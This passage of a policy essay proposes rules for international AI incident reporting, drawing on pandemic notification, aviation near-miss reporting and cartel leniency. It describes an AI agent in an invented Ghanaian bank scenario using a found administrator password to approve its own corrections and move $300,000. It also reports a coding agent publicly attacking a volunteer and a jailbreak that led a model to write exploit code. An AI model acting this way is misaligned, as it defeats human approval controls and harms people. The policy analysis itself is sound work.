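The response still resembles the Omicron travel bans, because it applied only to the source that someone had named. Jassy had told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him, but the controls covered only Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Fable identified several software vulnerabilities for the Amazon researchers and, in one case, wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and weaker models of its own, and all of them could write the same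 code. If these tests are right, withdrawing Fable did little against this technique, just as Canada's ban on travellers from southern Africa did little against Omicron while its border with the United States stayed open.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Officials on 12 June also could not know whether the same trick would unlock more dangerous abilities in a model that was better at hacking than any other. A short pause while experts checked was defensible for the same reason as a short flight suspension in November 2021. The way the government imposed the pause is harder to defend. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Without them, the company would have found it harder to know what to fix.

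Unlike the travel bans, the controls led to a fix. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The tradeoff is that Fable now refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to give them earlier access to new models. Judging by these promises, the controls did not make Anthropic less open, though it was in a poor position to offer less while trying to get its products back.

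### What the escalation proposal borrows from Annex 2

Gomez and colleagues published their proposal for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response in April 2026. They started with 27 possible considerations and kept eight criteria, which an assessor works through in a flow chart:

1. Did an AI system help to cause the event?
2. Is the event within the scheme's scope?
3. Is it one of a few kinds of event that always need an international response?
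4. Does it form a pattern with other incidents that have the same cause?
5. What kind of harm did it do, and how severe was the harm?
6. Could it spread across borders?
7. Is the harm irreversible?
8. Was it a near miss or a warning of worse to come?

The assessor reaches one of three results: "escalate", which calls for international mobilisation; "alert", which calls for information or help with capacity; or no action. An alert would suit a country that has found a problem but lacks the experts to investigate it or power over the foreign developer.

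The third criterion is based on the IHR's always-notifiable diseases. It covers events such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights, and a system escaping its developer's control. As under the IHR, nobody has to wait for a confirmed cause before reporting. It also doesn't matter whether anyone intended the harm, just as a government must report an unusual outbreak whether it began naturally or in a laboratory.

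The four questions in Annex 2 carry over less completely:

| Question in Annex 2 | Counterpart in the AI proposal |
|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | The kind and severity of harm |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | No separate criterion, because the researchers did not think novelty was enough by itself |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Spread across borders |
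| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | None |

The last gap matters most for countries in South Africa's position. The AI proposal has no criterion for how much a report may harm the reporter, and it leaves the responsibilities of institutions to later work. It therefore adapts the notification half of the IHR bargain but omits other governments' promise of restraint. Governments have seldom kept that promise, so little may be lost by omitting it, but the proposal's designers will need to give governments some other reason to report.

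Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. One of the alerts concerned an AI coding agent that researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code. One of the escalated incidents was a Russian influence campaign that had produced no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors had found it, so a scheme that relied only on developers would have missed it. The researchers acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every kind of risk and that other assessors might judge the same incidents differently.

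### Confidential reporting in aviation and other fields

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

The US aviation regulator responded by creating a confidential reporting system, which opened in 1976. Pilots were unlikely to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA receives the reports and removes the names. The regulator also normally waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots who have broken the rules in the previous five years.

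Denmark offers some evidence that such protection increases reporting. In 2001 it made incident reporting compulsory for aviation staff, while promising confidentiality and freedom from punishment in most cases. Its air traffic control service received more than 900 reports in the year after the change, up from about 15 in the year before it. The requirement and the protections began together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The increase also does not prove that flying became safer, though investigators can learn only from the near misses they hear about.

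Competition law takes the idea further by offering immunity even to deliberate wrongdoers. In 1993 the US Justice Department began guaranteeing immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess before an investigation started. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The policy works because each member fears that another will confess first. A developer has less to fear when it alone knows about a flaw, unless an outsider can also find it, as Amazon did with Fable.

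Two features of aviation do not carry over easily to AI. A pilot who ignores a hazard may die in the next crash, while an AI company's executives may face only a quarter of poor financial results. Anonymity is also much easier to preserve among tens of thousands of pilots than among a few developers. If NASA had removed Anthropic's name from a report in June 2026 about a model with record hacking skills, most readers would still have guessed whose model it was. Confidential reporting therefore suits employees and the many businesses that use AI better than it suits the leading developers. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses, although other high-risk industries routinely use them to detect danger.

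### Five rules and what they would cost

The health evidence supports some protections for those who report risks better than others. Each protection needs adjusting for AI developers, who may be responsible for the risks they report.

Restrictions imposed in response to a report should come with written reasons and an expiry date. Few of the Omicron restrictions had an expected end date, and the United States and Canada renewed Ebola restrictions on Uganda after its outbreak was over. A government that restricts an AI system, or a company that cuts off a country, could have 48 hours to give its reasons, as Article 43 requires for travel bans. The restriction would lapse after a few weeks unless renewed on current evidence. The main drawback is that a detailed explanation of a jailbreak can teach attackers to use it. The government could give the details only to the affected party, but then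 nobody else could judge whether they justified the restriction. An expiry date might also end a restriction before the developer has fixed the flaw.

Countries that report AI incidents should receive help. The strongest evidence for this from the health cases is that more countries reported meningitis once reporting brought them vaccines. A country that reports an AI incident might get engineers to examine the system's logs, an early repair, and money for people who lost income. Developers could pay for this through a yearly levy, as vaccine makers help fund the influenza laboratories they use. Developers should not receive the payments, or they would profit from building dangerous systems. The main drawback, besides the expense, is that governments might report trivial faults to get help. Limiting help to confirmed reports would reduce this problem but delay help to countries that lack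 the experts to confirm anything.

A second channel should let an international body receive reports from people other than the government or company concerned, and publish them without that government or company's consent after giving it a chance to reply. Reports about politically isolated countries rose after WHO gained a similar power in 2005, though the size of the increase is uncertain. Sidhu and colleagues point out that some AI harms are so diffuse that developers can learn of them only from the people affected. But a company could use the channel to get a competitor's product banned. Amazon's report about Anthropic was more credible than the same report from a competitor would have been, because Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Staff would have to check each claim, and they may not have time to do so when a warning is urgent. The channel would also leave the penalty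 for reporting as large as before, as in Ge's model, so it is a poor substitute for limits on restrictions.

Regulators should agree on common standards of evidence before they know who will report. In December 2021 British officials weighed South African data on severity without having said what evidence would persuade them, which is one reason it is still hard to tell whether they were cautious or prejudiced. The EU's rules for banks offer a model. According to Gomez and colleagues, the rules classify computer failures by effects such as duration, number of clients affected and economic impact, and do not require anyone to identify a culprit. An assessor could apply such criteria to a file with the country's name removed, as experimenters did with research abstracts.

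The people who write a standard also decide what it leaves out. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort an attack needs, and how easily others could find the technique. These scores would help officials decide whether a finding like Amazon's justifies withdrawing a model. But the scale applies only to jailbreaks, so it would not cover an AI agent that caused damage without anyone bypassing its safeguards. Standards can also exclude reporters who have good observations but poor records, as Ogoina had with mpox in 2017.

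Finally, a safe harbour should protect people who report promptly and in good faith, but not those whose negligence caused the danger. The meningitis study offers some support for this, though less than it does for rewards. China held back information about SARS, which shows why protection needs limits. The safe harbour could rule out fines based only on what a developer voluntarily reported. It should not stop regulators from withdrawing a dangerous model to protect users, or victims from claiming compensation.

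A serious drawback of the exclusion for negligence is that it gives developers that skipped safety tests, which have the most to hide, a reason to stay silent. Lawyers may advise even a careful company not to report when they cannot predict what a court will call negligent. A broader immunity would bring in more reports, but it would also weaken the incentive to be careful. The exclusion is easier to justify where a second channel exists, because a negligent company is then less likely to keep its secret.

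### An invented report from Ghana

Suppose a bank in Accra uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to find errors in its accounts. An American company built the agent, and the bank has told it to draft corrections for a manager to approve. One night the agent finds an administrator's password in a shared folder, uses it to approve 40 of its own corrections, and moves $300,000 between accounts. Staff reverse the transfers in the morning, so no customer loses money. The bank tells Ghana's cybersecurity agency, which must decide whether to report the incident internationally.

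Without the five rules, the agency publishes a statement. The developer replies that the bank set the agent up badly, and no foreign regulator has to investigate. Payment companies abroad take the statement as a sign that Ghanaian banks are insecure. They suspend some transfers for 50 days, which costs the country $200,000 a day, or $10 million in all. Three weeks after the statement, the agent does the same thing at a bank in Lisbon, whose managers had not heard of the problem.

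If the agency had kept quiet, there would have been a 20% chance that somebody else exposed the incident. In that case, Ghana would have lost the same $10 million, plus another $2 million from damage to its reputation. The expected cost of silence was 20% of $12 million, or $2.4 million, far less than the cost of reporting.

Now suppose that three of the rules apply. Any suspension expires after ten days unless the payment companies have evidence to renew it, so it costs $2 million. Ghana gets help worth $1 million if it reports. Bank employees and outside researchers can use a second channel, which raises the chance of exposure to 50%. The table shows the effect of each combination, using these invented figures:

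| Rules in force | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10m | $2.4m | Silence |
| Second channel only | $10m | $6m | Silence |
| Help only | $9m | $2.4m | Silence |
| Expiry date only | $2m | $0.8m | Silence |
| Help and second channel | $9m | $6m | Silence |
| Expiry date and help | $1m | $0.8m | Silence |
| Expiry date and second channel | $2m | $2m | Neither |
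| All three | $1m | $2m | Reporting |

With these numbers, no single rule is enough. The expiry date has the largest effect on the losses from reporting, but it also makes exposure less frightening, so the other two rules are also needed.

Common standards would affect what happened after the report. The agency would send its logs in an agreed format, and an assessor abroad would judge them before learning which country they came from. Under the escalation proposal, the incident would probably not trigger escalation automatically, because the agent had escaped the bank's control rather than its developer's. But banks in several countries use the same agent, so the assessor might well issue an alert. The Lisbon bank could then remove passwords from its shared folders before its own agent found one.

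The safe harbour matters earlier, when the bank decides whether to tell the agency. It would protect a bank that had taken reasonable care. If auditors had twice told the managers to move the password and they had not done so, the bank would lose that protection and the managers might prefer to say nothing. A junior employee could still report the incident through the second channel. The developer would also be negligent if it had ignored similar complaints from other customers, and reporting the Ghanaian incident would not excuse it.

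If the payment companies renewed their suspension once, for another ten days, Ghana would lose its advantage from reporting, because reporting and silence would each cost $3 million. Even without a renewal, Ghana would be $1 million worse off than if it could have been certain of hiding the incident, although its warning protected a bank in Lisbon. The rules would give Ghana's agency a reason to report, but fairness would require those who benefited from the warning to pay the remaining $1 million.
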